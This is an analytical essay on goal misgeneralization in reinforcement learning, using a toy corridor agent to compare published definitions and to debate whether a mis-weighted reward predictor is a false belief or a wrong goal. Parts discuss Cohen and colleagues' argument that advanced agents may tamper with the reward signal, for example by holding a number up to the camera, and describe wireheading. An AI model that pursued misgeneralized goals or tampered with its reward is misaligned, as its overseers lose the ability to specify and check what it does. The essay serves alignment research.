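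The method can also rank the candidate goals. After the straight walk, "reach the wall" is 127 times as probable as "reach the coin". But this ranking doesn't recover the reward predictor, since weights of 2 and 8 produce the same walk as weights of 0 and 10. The tie in the bare corridor also shows how much the result depends on which goals and devices are listed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define and that the computation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

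### Retained capabilities and another goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, wanted a definition that would apply to any learning system, including systems trained without reinforcement learning. It has two building blocks:

- A model is capable of a task in some setting if people can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with training a model from scratch. Shah and colleagues call this wording provisional.
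- A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model already does the corresponding task well in that setting, without any tuning.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one. Under this definition, the model need not represent the other goal internally or desire to pursue it, whereas Ngo and colleagues are concerned with goals that a network does represent internally.

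The corridor agent's intended goal is to reach the coin. Tuning it to do so is about as quick as it could be, because a single rewarded contact with a coin away from the wall is enough to correct the weights. The agent's actual behaviour is consistent with reaching the wall, which it does perfectly, but not with reaching the coin. This definition therefore covers the agent too.

Shah and colleagues add a capability condition to the definition given by Langosco and colleagues. Under this condition, if a model couldn't carry out the intended goal in the test setting, its failure counts as a capability failure, even if its behaviour looked purposeful.

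They also work through an example that closely resembles the corridor, in which an assistant books flights for a user called Alice. It learns a reward function with three weights, for a flight's cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, by searching for weights that reproduce her past choices. Alice once took a non-stop night flight costing 7 units. The alternatives were a night flight with one stop for 4 and a day flight with one stop for 8. Her true weights are −1, −5 and −3, which give these flights scores of −10, −12 and −13. The assistant happens to learn weights of 1, −5 and 2, which give 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights rank the flight she chose highest, just as every pair with a + b = 10 fits the corridor's training rewards. In the test, the assistant picks the flight with the highest learned reward, which is the worst one available to her.

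Shah and colleagues classify the flight case as goal misgeneralization. Their example has no transition model and no perception that could fail, so the only fault is a learned reward function with the wrong weights. By that precedent, the corridor agent belongs in the same class. The precedent is less clear about whether the fault is a wrong goal or a false belief, because they say that the assistant chooses as though Alice prefers expensive night flights, which could equally describe a false belief about Alice.

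Both definitions depend on how an agent behaves in a particular setting, so an agent can meet them in one setting and not in another without any change to its reward predictor or anything else it has learned. The corridor agent with a = b = 5 goes to the coin or to the wall depending on how far away the wall is, so both definitions apply in one layout and neither applies in the other. Shah and colleagues accept this consequence and note that, under their definition, a system has no unique revealed objective.

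### Optimal for another utility

A newer formal definition comes from work on a different problem, how to train an AI system to report its beliefs honestly. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, describe the training objective as a utility function U. An agent goal misgeneralizes if it meets two conditions:

1. In the training situations, its policy is optimal for U.
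2. In the new situations, its policy is optimal for some other utility Ũ but very suboptimal for U, meaning that its expected U is far below what the best policy would get.

The corridor agent always reached the coin in training. In the test, its policy is optimal for a utility that rewards contact with the wall. That policy earns a discounted return of 0 under R, while the best policy earns 8.57, so both conditions hold.

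Friedl and colleagues also prove that training can't rule this out if two utilities favour the same policies in every training situation and the training method may return any agent that does well in those situations. In the corridor, "touch the coin" and "touch the wall" are two such utilities.

The phrase "some other utility" needs a restriction that the definition doesn't state. Every policy is optimal for a utility that assigns the same value to every outcome, and also for one that rewards exactly the actions the policy takes, so without a restriction even an agent that acts incoherently would count as pursuing something. Shah and colleagues require a non-trivial task, and Langosco and colleagues use their prior over goals. "Reach the wall" is simple enough to qualify under either approach, so the verdict on the corridor case doesn't depend on which one is used.

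### A correct reward predictor and a hidden coin

In another version of the case, the agent has the correct weights, a = 10 and b = 0, but a screen hides the coin, which again lies three steps to the left. The agent therefore estimates that the coin is at the end wall, as it was in training. It walks to the wall and collects nothing.

This agent is mistaken about where the coin is. Its reward predictor assigns 10 to coins and 0 to walls, so few people would say that the agent has the wrong goal.

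The definition of Langosco and colleagues still applies. It depends only on the test reward and the trajectory, which are the same as for the agent with weights of 2 and 8, so the two mixtures are exactly equal. In their gridworld calculation, each candidate goal is a square, and each candidate agent heads for its own square except when it takes a random step. The calculation has no term for an agent that wants the cheese but is wrong about where it is.

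A published example exposes the same oversight. Langosco and colleagues introduce goal misgeneralization with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" once it is moved, and so navigates competently to the wrong place. Failing to recognize a coin is an error of perception. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their replication of CoinRun, the standard agent received nearly the same rewards as when the coin was visible. So we can't tell from that agent's score whether it saw the coin and ignored it or never registered it.

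The checks that experimenters use in practice have the same limitation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* tests whether low reward comes from incompetence or from a proxy goal (one that coincided with the intended goal in training). It measures how well agents do on levels where the two goals call for the same behaviour, and how much reward they would get if the proxy goal were rewarded instead. In one game, a mouse needs keys to open chests. The researchers couldn't easily define a proxy reward for this game, so they counted the keys the mouse carried. Levels where the goals differ have at most three reachable chests, so carrying more than three keys suggests that the agent puts too much weight on collecting them. These are good tests for incompetence, but the hidden-coin agent would pass the first two, since it reaches the coin whenever the coin is at the wall and would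 get full reward if reaching the wall were rewarded.

Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on where the hidden coin lies in the test. If it is always three steps to the left, a few examples would teach the agent to go left without seeing the coin. The agent then counts as capable of the intended goal, and its failure is again goal misgeneralization. If the coin lies on either side at random, tuning can't teach the agent to walk straight to a coin it can't see. Its failure then looks like a lack of capability or information.

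Friedl and colleagues provide the most exact answer, because they judge a policy against the best policy with the same observations. The comparison covers a whole distribution of test episodes, as it would in an experiment. In the corridor it looks like this, where every coin is behind a screen and lies either three steps to the left or at the wall:

| Share of episodes with the coin on the left | Average for going left | Average for going right | The agent, which goes right, is |
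|---|---|---|---|
| all | 8.57 | 0 | very suboptimal |
| half | 4.29 | 3.68 | slightly suboptimal |
| 1 in 100 | 0.09 | 7.28 | optimal |

Only the top row is goal misgeneralization. In the bottom row, the agent occasionally walks to the wall and gets no reward, but no agent with the same observations could do better on average. Under this definition, bad luck therefore doesn't count as goal misgeneralization, but a repeated mistake does, even when the reward predictor is perfect.

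Friedl and colleagues can draw the missing distinction, because they separate the true model of the environment from the agent's subjective model, which contains its beliefs. Their example is two football referees. One trusts assistants who are right 99% of the time and passes on one of their rare errors. The other wrongly thinks his assistants have taken bribes and ignores their reports, which are always correct. Both referees are trying to make the right call, but the first lacked information, while Friedl and colleagues attribute the second one's mistake to a lack of capability.

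In the corridor, the agent that corresponds to the second referee has correct weights and a plain view of the coin, but still believes the coin is at the wall. According to the discussion of the referees, this agent lacks capability, but under the formal definition it goal misgeneralizes, because its policy is optimal for touching the wall and earns no reward under R. The two answers differ because Friedl and colleagues use the subjective model to define honesty, but their definition of goal misgeneralization refers only to the true environment.

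In the published sense, goal misgeneralization is a category of behaviour. It works well for separating agents that efficiently pursue something unrewarded from agents that break down. Shah and colleagues extend it to image classifiers. One classifier had seen wolves only in pictures with snow, so it labelled any animal in snow a wolf. They interpret this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting snow, but most people would call it a mistake about which animal is in the picture. Someone can therefore correctly classify the corridor agent's behaviour as goal misgeneralization and still not know whether a belief or a goal is at fault.

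### Dynamics, reward and the inputs of a goal

One remark by Langosco and colleagues would settle the question. They write that reinforcement learning allows a formal distinction between capabilities and goals, which "roughly correspond" to understanding the environment's dynamics and understanding its reward function. By that distinction, a wrong transition model is a capability failure and a wrong reward predictor is a goal failure. The corridor agent with weights of 2 and 8 has a perfect transition model, so its goal must have failed.

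This conclusion follows from how the remark divides up the agent. A defender of the belief reading would say that the reward for a coin is a fact about the environment like any other, and that an agent can be wrong about it. The remark gives no reason to treat this fact differently from the fact that walls stop you. It even mentions understanding the reward function, and to understand something is to grasp facts about it. The remark is also a passing comment in an introduction, qualified by "roughly", and shouldn't be given much weight.

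The remark also conflicts with the formal definition in the same paper. One agent from the earlier checks had the correct weights but a transition model that always predicted a coin at the end wall. This is a capability failure according to the remark, because the agent misunderstands the dynamics, but goal misgeneralization under the formal definition, because the agent takes the same walk and gets just as little reward. The hidden-coin agent fits neither half of the remark, since it understands both the dynamics and the reward and is wrong only about the current state.

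Langosco later wrote in an online discussion that the definition had many flaws, but that every alternative he knew of had flaws of similar size. One flaw is that the reward function R takes environment states and actions as inputs, while an agent's inner goal takes whatever the agent's world model contains, which may include things the environment's states leave out.

The corridor shows what goes wrong when one is translated into the other. Let s be a state of the environment and e(s) the internal state that stands for it when the agent plans. Expressed in terms of the environment, the reward that the agent appears to optimize is

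R′(s) = r̂(e(s)).

For the agent with weights of 2 and 8, e is accurate and r̂ is wrong, so R′ is 8 at the wall and 2 at the coin. For the hidden-coin agent, r̂ is accurate and e is wrong. Its planner represents a coin at the wall, so R′ is 10 at the wall and 0 at the coin's real location. In both cases, R′ is higher at the wall than at the coin. A definition that uses R′ combines what the agent takes its situation to be with what it rates highly, and observing the walk can't separate the two.

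Langosco also thought that extending a reward function beyond the training distribution was generally dubious. The corridor avoids this problem because its rules specify what reward R gives in the test, and CoinRun avoids it because the game's program rewards reaching the coin wherever it is. The problem can be serious in other cases. If nobody has settled what the reward should be in a new situation, nobody can say that the agent's reward there is low, so the definition can't be applied.

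### Whether predicting reward is a capability

Shah and colleagues do not separate dynamics from reward in this way. Their definition requires the model to keep the capabilities needed for the intended goal, so it matters whether predicting reward is one of them.

If predicting reward isn't one of the relevant capabilities, then those capabilities are ones such as seeing the coin, moving and planning a route. The corridor agent has all of these, so its failure is goal misgeneralization. One could defend this answer by arguing that the task is to reach the coin, which a system could do without predicting reward. Model-free agents routinely act without such predictions.

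The corridor agent's failure stays in the same category even if predicting reward does count as a capability. For Shah and colleagues, an agent has a capability if quick tuning would produce it. One informative example would correct the corridor agent's weights, so it has this capability in their sense, even though it chooses by predicted reward and can't reliably get to coins while its predictions are wrong.

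The classification changes only if the correction is slow. If the encoder leaves the coin out of the internal state, someone would have to retrain the encoder and not just the reward head. If that took nearly as long as training a new agent, the failure would be one of capability. Shah and colleagues draw this line in their flight example, where "quick tuning" means changing the three weights directly. The assistant is then capable of choosing the most expensive flight, but not the one with the fewest daytime flights, because it has no feature for daytime flights.

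Shah and colleagues clearly don't mean that an agent has a capability only when it is exercising it. On that stricter reading, every harmful error in a reward predictor would be a capability failure, and a planning agent could hardly ever misgeneralize its goal through that component. The flight-booking assistant would also have to be reclassified as a capability failure, since its learned reward mispredicts what Alice will choose.

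This definition classifies a wrong r̂ by how quickly it could be corrected. That is useful to know when repairing the agent, but it is a separate question from whether the error is a belief or a goal. People can hold some false beliefs that one glance would correct and others that take years to change. The definition also sets no threshold for "quickly", so two investigators could agree on every measurement and still classify the same badly encoded coin differently.

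### One remedy for both kinds of failure

Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a reason to doubt that capability and goal failures need separate repairs, as one would expect if they came from separate parts of a planning agent. The thesis deals with agents that generate target states while planning and then try to reach them, though some of these states are impossible to reach. In one test game, the agent has to find a sword and a shield before it confronts a monster, and it can't put either down. Once it has picked up the sword, it can't reach any state in which it has no sword, but an agent that misjudges this may head for one anyway.

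The proposed remedy is an evaluator, an extra learned component that estimates how many steps the agent would need to reach a target and rejects targets the agent can't reach. Zhao calls wrong estimates of this sort feasibility delusions, and also trains the evaluator on impossible targets so that it produces fewer such delusions.

Zhao considers the split between capability and goal misgeneralization a sensible abstraction for describing behaviour, but doesn't build on it. Zhao thinks reducing feasibility delusions reduces both kinds of failure. Judging whether a target is within reach is a matter of capability, because it requires knowing what the agent can do and how it would get there. An agent that judges this well is also less likely to favour a bad target, which reduces goal misgeneralization. Both improvements come from more accurate estimates of a fact, namely whether the target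 can be reached.

Zhao bases this argument on the design of these agents and doesn't report separate measurements of the two kinds of failure. The argument also concerns whether a target is reachable, not how much reward it gives. An evaluator of this kind wouldn't help the corridor agent, because the wall is reachable in six steps. Still, the argument weakens the assumption that each category has its own faulty component. The thesis goes further and classes goal misgeneralization as a form of delusional planning, where a delusion is an obviously false belief that the agent can't reject.

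## The case for calling it a false belief

The published definitions don't settle the question, so an argument for either answer has to rest on what the reward predictor does. On the belief reading, the corridor agent with weights of 2 and 8 has reward as its goal but is wrong about what produces it. It walks to the wall because it wrongly predicts reward there, just as someone with an old timetable walks to the wrong platform expecting to find their train.

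Spelled out, the argument is this:

1. Training fits r̂ to a fact, the reward that the agent received.
2. That fact makes each prediction correct or incorrect. At the wall, r̂ is 8 and R is 0, so the prediction is too high by 8.
3. New rewards correct a wrong prediction.
4. Designers build r̂ into the world model, next to the parts that predict everything else.
5. The goal is to get reward. It sits in the planner's code, which picks the plan with the most predicted reward whatever r̂ happens to contain.

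### One prediction among several

DreamerV3 shows how little the training of r̂ differs from that of its neighbours. Hafner and colleagues list the reward predictor as one of six parts of the world model. It reads the same internal state as the decoder, which reconstructs the image, and the continue predictor, which estimates whether the episode will go on. A single loss trains all three:

loss = −ln p(image | state) − ln p(reward | state) − ln p(continues | state).

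Each term is large when the model gave a low probability to what happened. Suppose the continue predictor wrongly expects the episode to end whenever the agent opens a door. We would call that a mistake about the game. On the belief reading, an error in the middle term is the same kind of mistake.

*Free Will Belief as a consequence of Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes in passing that the reward signal can count as one more dimension of the environment's state, special only because the agent's objective is to maximize it. So reward is a goal because of that objective, which is separate from the part of the agent that predicts reward. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) includes feedback about reward among the things a world model may provide, along with predicted dynamics and rendered views.

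Other designers separate beliefs from goals differently. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) divides an agent into a belief, a probability distribution over possible environments, and a utility function, which scores what happens. In one of its set-ups the agent has a reward predictor, which the paper treats as part of the utility function. The paper's successor, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), describes an agent that computes reward by applying an inferred reward function to its current belief, so the reward function is again separate from the belief.

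Their reward predictor serves a different purpose from PlaNet's. It uses data such as demonstrations or stated preferences to learn what a human wants, and converts this into a reward signal for the rest of the agent. Still, the fourth step of the argument is weak, because designers may group components together only because they are convenient to train that way. The case therefore has to rest on the other steps.

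### The shopping list and the detective's record

Philosophers often distinguish beliefs from desires by their direction of fit. Beliefs should match the world, whereas the world should be made to match desires. *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire* (Sobel and Copp, 2001) traces the idea to an example by Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases differ from his list, the mistake is in what he did, but if they differ from the detective's record, the mistake is in the record.

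In training, the predicted reward r̂ works like the detective's record. If r̂ is 8 and the actual reward is 0, gradient descent lowers r̂, and nothing in the procedure raises the reward. When the agent plans, r̂ works like an item on the shopping list. The planner finds an imagined state with a high r̂, and the agent moves until it reaches that state, leaving r̂ unchanged.

So r̂ seems to have both directions of fit, but the philosopher Michael Smith has argued that no state can. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain a reply that also helps here, which is that the two directions can belong to different contents. For example, someone who believes that racism is wrong wants there to be less racism, but doesn't want racism to stop being wrong.

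Similarly, the corridor agent's record is "touching the wall gives a reward of 8". If the agent desired this to be true, it would try to make it true, perhaps by tampering with whatever assigns the rewards, but it only tries to touch the wall. A defender of the belief reading can therefore say that the agent has one desire, for reward, and that this desire and a false record together lead it to the wall.

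This reply removes a contradiction, but it doesn't show that r̂ is a record rather than a wish to touch the wall with a strength of 8. The correction in training is better evidence that it is a record, and Smith's account of direction of fit seems to support this reading. As Sobel and Copp quote him, a belief that p tends to disappear when the person has a perception with the content that not p, while a desire that p tends to endure and disposes the person to bring p about.

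Sobel and Copp offer a counterexample to relying on correction alone. Sue supports the 49ers, an American football team, but stops wanting them to win when they start to lose. Her desire disappears in the face of contrary evidence, yet it was a real desire. An r̂ that falls after an unrewarded visit to the wall could likewise be a goal that fades when it goes unrewarded.

However, the 49ers' defeat doesn't make Sue's wish inaccurate, whereas a reward of 0 makes a prediction of 8 too high by 8. The squared-error correction is proportional to that gap. We can say how wrong r̂ is and in which direction, which is hard to do for a wish.

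Sobel and Copp also doubt that direction of fit can define belief. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road still believes the road is dry, because the driver thinks the appearance is misleading. A contrary perception overturns a belief only if the person accepts the perception as accurate, and accepting it already involves having a belief. The normative version, on which beliefs *should* match the world, is also circular, because it presupposes that beliefs can be true while desires can only be satisfied, which is the difference it was meant to explain. Direction of fit therefore describes well what r̂ does in training and in planning, but it can't prove that r̂ is a belief.

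### Rival hypotheses about where reward comes from

In the simple version of the belief reading, the agent has one belief about what earns reward. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed a richer version in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), in which the agent weighs several hypotheses against each other. Their argument concerns very advanced agents that have to learn what earns reward as they act. Cohen explains it in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, using the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent has to guess in the first few plays what the reward depends on, test its guesses, and use what it has learned in the remaining plays.

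His main example starts with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, which correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Two hypotheses now explain everything the agent has experienced:

- On the distal model, the reward is the number on the box. It comes from an outcome in the world.
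- On the proximal model, the reward is the number that the camera sees. It comes from the signal on its way to the agent.

Cohen considers both models equally correct as long as nobody interferes with the signal. The agent could distinguish them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the distal model.

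An agent won't necessarily take both models seriously. For a chess program, "I get reward when I win" is a much simpler hypothesis than one that involves a planet, a computer on it and a process in the computer that scores games. Cohen expects such a program to take the simple hypothesis for granted. But an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers needs little more to form the proximal model.

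The corridor adds a second ambiguity, because the outcome in the world could be contact with the coin or contact with the wall. Three of the possible hypotheses make these predictions:

| Hypothesis | Coin and wall together (training) | Wall alone | Coin alone | Neither, but someone writes a 10 into the reward channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the coin pays | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Touching the wall pays | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
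| The received number is the reward, and the coin normally sets it | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Training supplied only the first column of numbers, where all three agree.

Everitt and Hutter's division into belief and utility makes this precise. For an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, the utility is the discounted sum of the rewards it receives, and this never changes. All uncertainty about what brings reward belongs to the belief. The agent rates a plan by

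value = Σ_ν ξ(ν) · E_ν[discounted sum of rewards],

where each ν is a possible environment, ξ(ν) is the probability that the agent assigns to it, and E_ν is the average outcome of the plan if ν is the true one.

A corridor agent that considers only the first two hypotheses in the table, with a probability of 0.2 for the coin and 0.8 for the wall, values going left at 0.2 · 10 · 0.95³ ≈ 1.71 and going right at 0.8 · 10 · 0.95⁶ ≈ 5.88. Weights of 2 and 8 gave the same values. Any pair of weights a and b between 0 and 10 that fits the training rewards leads to the same first choice as probabilities of a/10 and b/10. The failing agent therefore acts as if it were 80% sure that walls give reward. Nothing in its training contradicted that, so its error resembles a reasonable guess that turned out to be wrong.

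The two agents predict different rewards for the coin after the first unrewarded visit to the wall. The agent with two hypotheses can rule out the wall as the source of reward, so it predicts 10 for the coin, although it has never touched a coin away from the wall. If an agent with weights a = 2 and b = 8 learns from the new episode alone, b falls to 0 but a stays at 2. To reach a = 10, it also needs to fit its old episodes, where a + b = 10. This is much the same inference as the first agent's, but the second agent can make it only if it has kept the old data.

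In the interview, Cohen applies this view to goal misgeneralization. The interviewer describes an agent that has always found a star on the right side of the screen until one appears on the left. Cohen thinks the agent should try whichever explanation it finds most plausible and change its behaviour at once if it gets no reward. In his view, an agent that keeps running right isn't open-minded enough to entertain the truth. He calls this a failure to form and test hypotheses, and expects it to limit how capable such an agent can become.

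### What the agent wants on this reading

If r̂ is a belief, every agent with this design has the same final goal, which is to get reward. An agent that seeks coins and one that avoids them differ only in what they believe. Saying they share a goal is no odder than saying that two investors with opposite portfolios both want money.

The idea is related to the well-known reward hypothesis in reinforcement learning, according to which we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the dogmas that have shaped the field. The belief reading needs only the narrower claim that this particular kind of agent maximizes reward, which could be true even if many human purposes don't fit the pattern.

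Calling the error a false belief requires defining "reward." *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that some authors treat the reward signal and the reward function as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and perhaps distorted information about a true reward function, which defines what the designers really want. Both views describe the agent as a mechanism that learns the reward function more or less perfectly, as does the false-belief reading.

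PlaNet and Dreamer fit r̂ to the numbers they received. The natural conclusion is that they want to receive high numbers and value the coin only as a source of them. This holds even for the corridor agent with the correct weights, a = 10 and b = 0. It goes to the coin because it correctly believes that coins produce high numbers, and it would abandon coins if it came to believe something else produced higher ones. So on the belief reading, even a well-trained agent doesn't have the goal of getting the coin. If it is advanced enough, it may go after the signal itself, which is the danger Cohen's article is about.

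Cohen would say that a chess program "believes reward comes from winning at chess", while others would say that it just wants to win. If the program is entirely convinced, he regards these as two ways of saying the same thing. He prefers to speak of belief because it draws attention to how strongly the program must favour one hypothesis from the start, which helps researchers notice when an agent might not be so sure.

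The frozen corridor agent has a single r̂ and cannot consider another. By Cohen's standard, then, "it believes that walls give reward" and "it wants to touch walls" may not differ at all. The belief reading is distinct only for an agent that could come to think otherwise, either because it is still learning or because it already has an alternative hypothesis.

### Rewards that nobody gives

A belief has to be about some fact, and after training there may be no such fact. PlaNet and a trained Dreamer agent can both act with the reward signal switched off. With the signal off in the corridor, the agent receives nothing at the wall, and it would receive nothing at the coin either. If r̂ predicts the reward the agent receives, then a prediction of 8 at the wall is false, and the correct agent's prediction of 10 at the coin is wrong by even more.

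Cohen describes a related difficulty that arises if the designers give the agent a button signal that means "this reward doesn't count". While the button is pressed, the agent sees no reward, so a hypothesis can assign any number to those moments without conflicting with the evidence.

The best reply is that r̂ predicts what R *would* give under the rules that applied in training. The corridor's rules assign 0 to touching the wall alone, although no agent did that in training. A state can therefore have a true reward even if no agent has visited it or received a reward there, so r̂ can predict that reward wrongly.

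Agents can also get evidence about such states. Everitt and Hutter discuss "decoupled" data, which is data about the reward in situations other than the current one, including hypothetical ones. In the corridor, a designer could tell the agent that walls give no reward. Everitt and Hutter argue that with rich enough decoupled data, an agent could infer the true utility function even if some of the data were corrupt. When the only data are the rewards themselves, however, a good situation and one that only looks good because of corrupted data may predict the same rewards.

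This reply works only where a rule covers the new state. Suppose the rewards came from a person who pressed a button whenever the agent reached a gold coin, and the test corridor contains a silver one. If the person never considered silver coins, there may be no answer to what the reward would have been. Langosco's doubts about extending reward functions beyond training apply fully here.

A defender could say that the designers' preferences supply the missing fact. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that human preferences are too complex to codify, so AI systems operate with misspecified objectives. Preferences might then settle cases that no written reward covers. But PlaNet never fitted r̂ to anyone's preferences. By that standard, an r̂ that matched R perfectly would be false wherever the designers had rewarded the wrong thing,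 and their error would become the agent's false belief. It seems better to accept that where R has no value, r̂ is neither true nor false, and the belief reading doesn't apply.

### A belief that never changes

If a frozen agent touches the wall a thousand times and receives no reward, r̂ will still be 8. On Smith's account, a belief should tend to disappear under such conditions, while a desire endures and keeps the agent trying. In this respect r̂ resembles a desire, because it stays the same and the agent keeps going to the wall as a result.

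Sobel and Copp's examples suggest that a belief can persist despite contrary evidence. Fred is sure that it won't rain. He sees enormous black clouds approaching and agrees that it looks like rain, but he remains sure. It would be strange to conclude that Fred only wishes for dry weather. Sobel and Copp also point out that facts don't dislodge a belief unless the person takes them in. A frozen PlaNet agent takes in no rewards, because it uses them only in training. The comparison is imperfect because Fred could still change his mind when he gets wet, while the frozen agent can't.

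A better answer is that freezing affects every learned part equally. If someone builds a wall across the corridor after training and the frozen transition model still predicts a clear path, the model is plainly wrong about the wall, even though it will never be updated. If r̂ couldn't be a belief because it never changes, the transition model couldn't contain beliefs either. The agent would then have no beliefs, and there would be no contrast between a false belief and a wrong goal.

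This answer defeats the objection but makes the belief reading depend on the agent's history. A frozen r̂ is connected to R because training once fitted it to rewards. If an engineer had instead typed in the weights 2 and 8 by hand, as instructions about what to seek, the agent would behave identically in every situation, yet few people would call its weights a belief about what is rewarded. Someone who thinks an agent's goals depend only on how it now works will not accept that its history makes the difference.

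### A single number without doubt

When the coin and the wall first appear apart, the corridor agent fails to notice that it doesn't know which of them mattered, though one might expect an agent with a belief about what gives reward to notice this. The corridor agent's r̂ is 8 at the wall, with no indication of whether this is well founded, and it has no reason to investigate.

Real reward predictors are only slightly better in this respect. PlaNet's has a fixed variance, so it gives every prediction the same uncertainty. DreamerV3's outputs probabilities for a range of possible rewards, a design Hafner and colleagues chose because rewards can be random. But the agent uses only the probability-weighted average, so an even split between 0 and 10 gives the same result as certainty of 5. The probabilities also describe how much rewards vary, not how much the agent knows. Every training reward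 in the corridor was 10, so such a predictor would learn to put all the probability on 10, and its output wouldn't show that two explanations fitted the data.

Everitt and Hutter suggest that even an ordinary neural network can loosely be described as having hypotheses. Each possible setting of the weights is a hypothesis, and the network's tendency to favour some settings resembles a probability distribution over them. They warn against reading too much into this comparison, which describes all the networks that training could have produced, whereas the trained agent has only one of them.

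A defender can reply that belief doesn't require doubt. Another of Sobel and Copp's characters, Jim, is sure that 2 + 2 = 4 and won't let any appearance change his mind, but he still believes it. A person can also be confidently wrong about where a bus stop is without ever having considered the alternatives. The corridor agent's lack of doubt makes it a poor inquirer, but its prediction can still be a belief.

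Designers can also add doubt while leaving the goal as it was. *EUBRL* (2025) describes a Bayesian agent that keeps track of its epistemic uncertainty about reward, the part of its uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge and not from chance. It models the reward for arriving in a particular next state separately from the probability of arriving there. Its uncertainty about the reward of an action is then

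U(s, a) = Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) · U(s, a, s′),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ a possible next state and U the epistemic uncertainty about reward. In the corridor, such an agent would know exactly where each step leads but could be highly uncertain about the reward for touching the wall alone, since it has never done so. It could then go and find out, if the answer was worth the extra steps.

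An agent of this kind fits the belief reading well, because it lacks information about the reward that one visit to the wall would supply. PlaNet and the corridor agent have no comparable measure. For them, the version with rival hypotheses at most describes how they act, so the belief reading has to rest on the simpler claim that training fitted r̂ to the rewards they received.

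## The case for calling it a wrong goal

The goal reading is based on how the finished agent chooses, whereas the belief reading relies on the agent's history, because training once fitted r̂ to real rewards. With weights of 2 and 8, the frozen corridor agent scores going to the coin at 1.71 and going to the wall at 5.88. It computes both scores using r̂, not R.

If the designers changed R so that touching the wall subtracted 100 points, this agent would still walk to the wall. If they left R alone and changed the weights to 10 and 0, it would turn left. On the goal reading, whatever ranks outcomes for an agent in this way is its goal, whether it came from training or from an engineer. So with weights of 2 and 8, this agent's goal is mostly to touch walls and to a lesser degree to touch coins.

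Ngo and colleagues mention that people evolved goals that correlated with genetic fitness among our ancestors, such as gaining social approval. Wanting approval doesn't make someone mistaken about how many descendants it will bring, and they may never have thought about it. Similarly, the corridor agent can want to touch walls because wall-touching once correlated with reward. The parallel is imperfect because r̂ gives its output in the units of R and training calculates its error, whereas a craving for approval isn't an estimate of anything.

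### Planning towards favoured outcomes

The goal reading can use Ngo and colleagues' definition of a policy that plans towards internally represented goals. Such a policy consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes, which are its goals. The definition covers explicit reward models and anything inside a model-free network that plays a similar role.

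Ngo and colleagues give PlaNet as an example of an explicit case, provided its reward model has learned robust representations of the favoured outcomes. Only then do those outcomes count as PlaNet's goals. They say it is unclear which representations PlaNet learned. Their example of a model-based system that did learn robust ones is AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, in which researchers found human chess concepts such as king safety.

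The corridor agent meets the condition by construction, because its r̂ is built from two features, contact with the coin and contact with the wall, that are accurate in every layout. It therefore plans towards touching walls, and it has this goal even in a layout where it goes to the coin. An advantage of looking inside the agent is that the verdict doesn't change with the layout. The agent with a = b = 5 always has a partly wrong goal, whereas under the behavioural definitions it misgeneralizes in one layout and not in another.

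A real reward predictor might not meet the condition. Suppose a trained network detects "wall" by a bright vertical stripe near the edge of the image. In the test, r̂ might be 8 at the wall in one light, 1 in another, and 6 in front of an open door. The agent could still walk efficiently to whichever place scored highest at the moment, but it would favour no stable set of outcomes, and "it wants to touch walls" would predict its behaviour badly. A sparse reward that the predictor misses, as DreamerV3's did, isn't much of a goal either. So on this definition, a wrong r̂ is a wrong goal only if its errors lead the agent to favour a stable set of outcomes.

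Robustness comes in degrees, and Ngo and colleagues don't say how much a goal requires. An investigator would have to vary the lighting, the viewpoint and the layout and check whether r̂ still rates the same kind of outcome highly.

### Desires and the process that edits them

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes planning agents in a way that includes both R and r̂. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* (2021), he imagines a desire-driven agent, DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a demon that can edit her desires. The demon sees both the reward signal and how far DEDRA thinks her desires are being met, and it tries to make the two agree. If she gave 10 points of desire to a scenario that brings a reward of −5, the demon adjusts her desires to shrink the gap.

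DEDRA's desires correspond to a real agent's reward predictor and value function, and the demon corresponds to the procedure that updates them. Byrnes assumes that the agent can observe only the rewards it gets and can't query the true reward function about hypothetical situations, so DEDRA has only her desires to guide her when she plans. Byrnes concludes that DEDRA and the demon together are a reward-maximizing agent, while DEDRA, the part that plans, is trying to do something else.

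The demon doesn't understand the world, what determines the reward, or what the desires mean, so it has to use rules of thumb, such as giving credit to whatever DEDRA is thinking about when an unexpected reward arrives. The corridor fits this description well. The demon credited 8 of the 10 units of reward to the wall and 2 to the coin only because the wall registered more strongly. After that, the prediction was exactly right in every training episode, so the demon had nothing left to correct.

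Byrnes calls this effect "finders keepers". A child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards, and years later learns that certain brain signals predict the same rewards. This doesn't by itself make the child want the signals, because candy already accounts for the rewards and credit is no longer being assigned. On the belief reading, an agent wants reward and values candy only as a source of it, whereas on Byrnes's model the agent wants the candy itself. It could also come to want the reward signal if the signal happened to get some of the credit, but this would normally be one desire among several.

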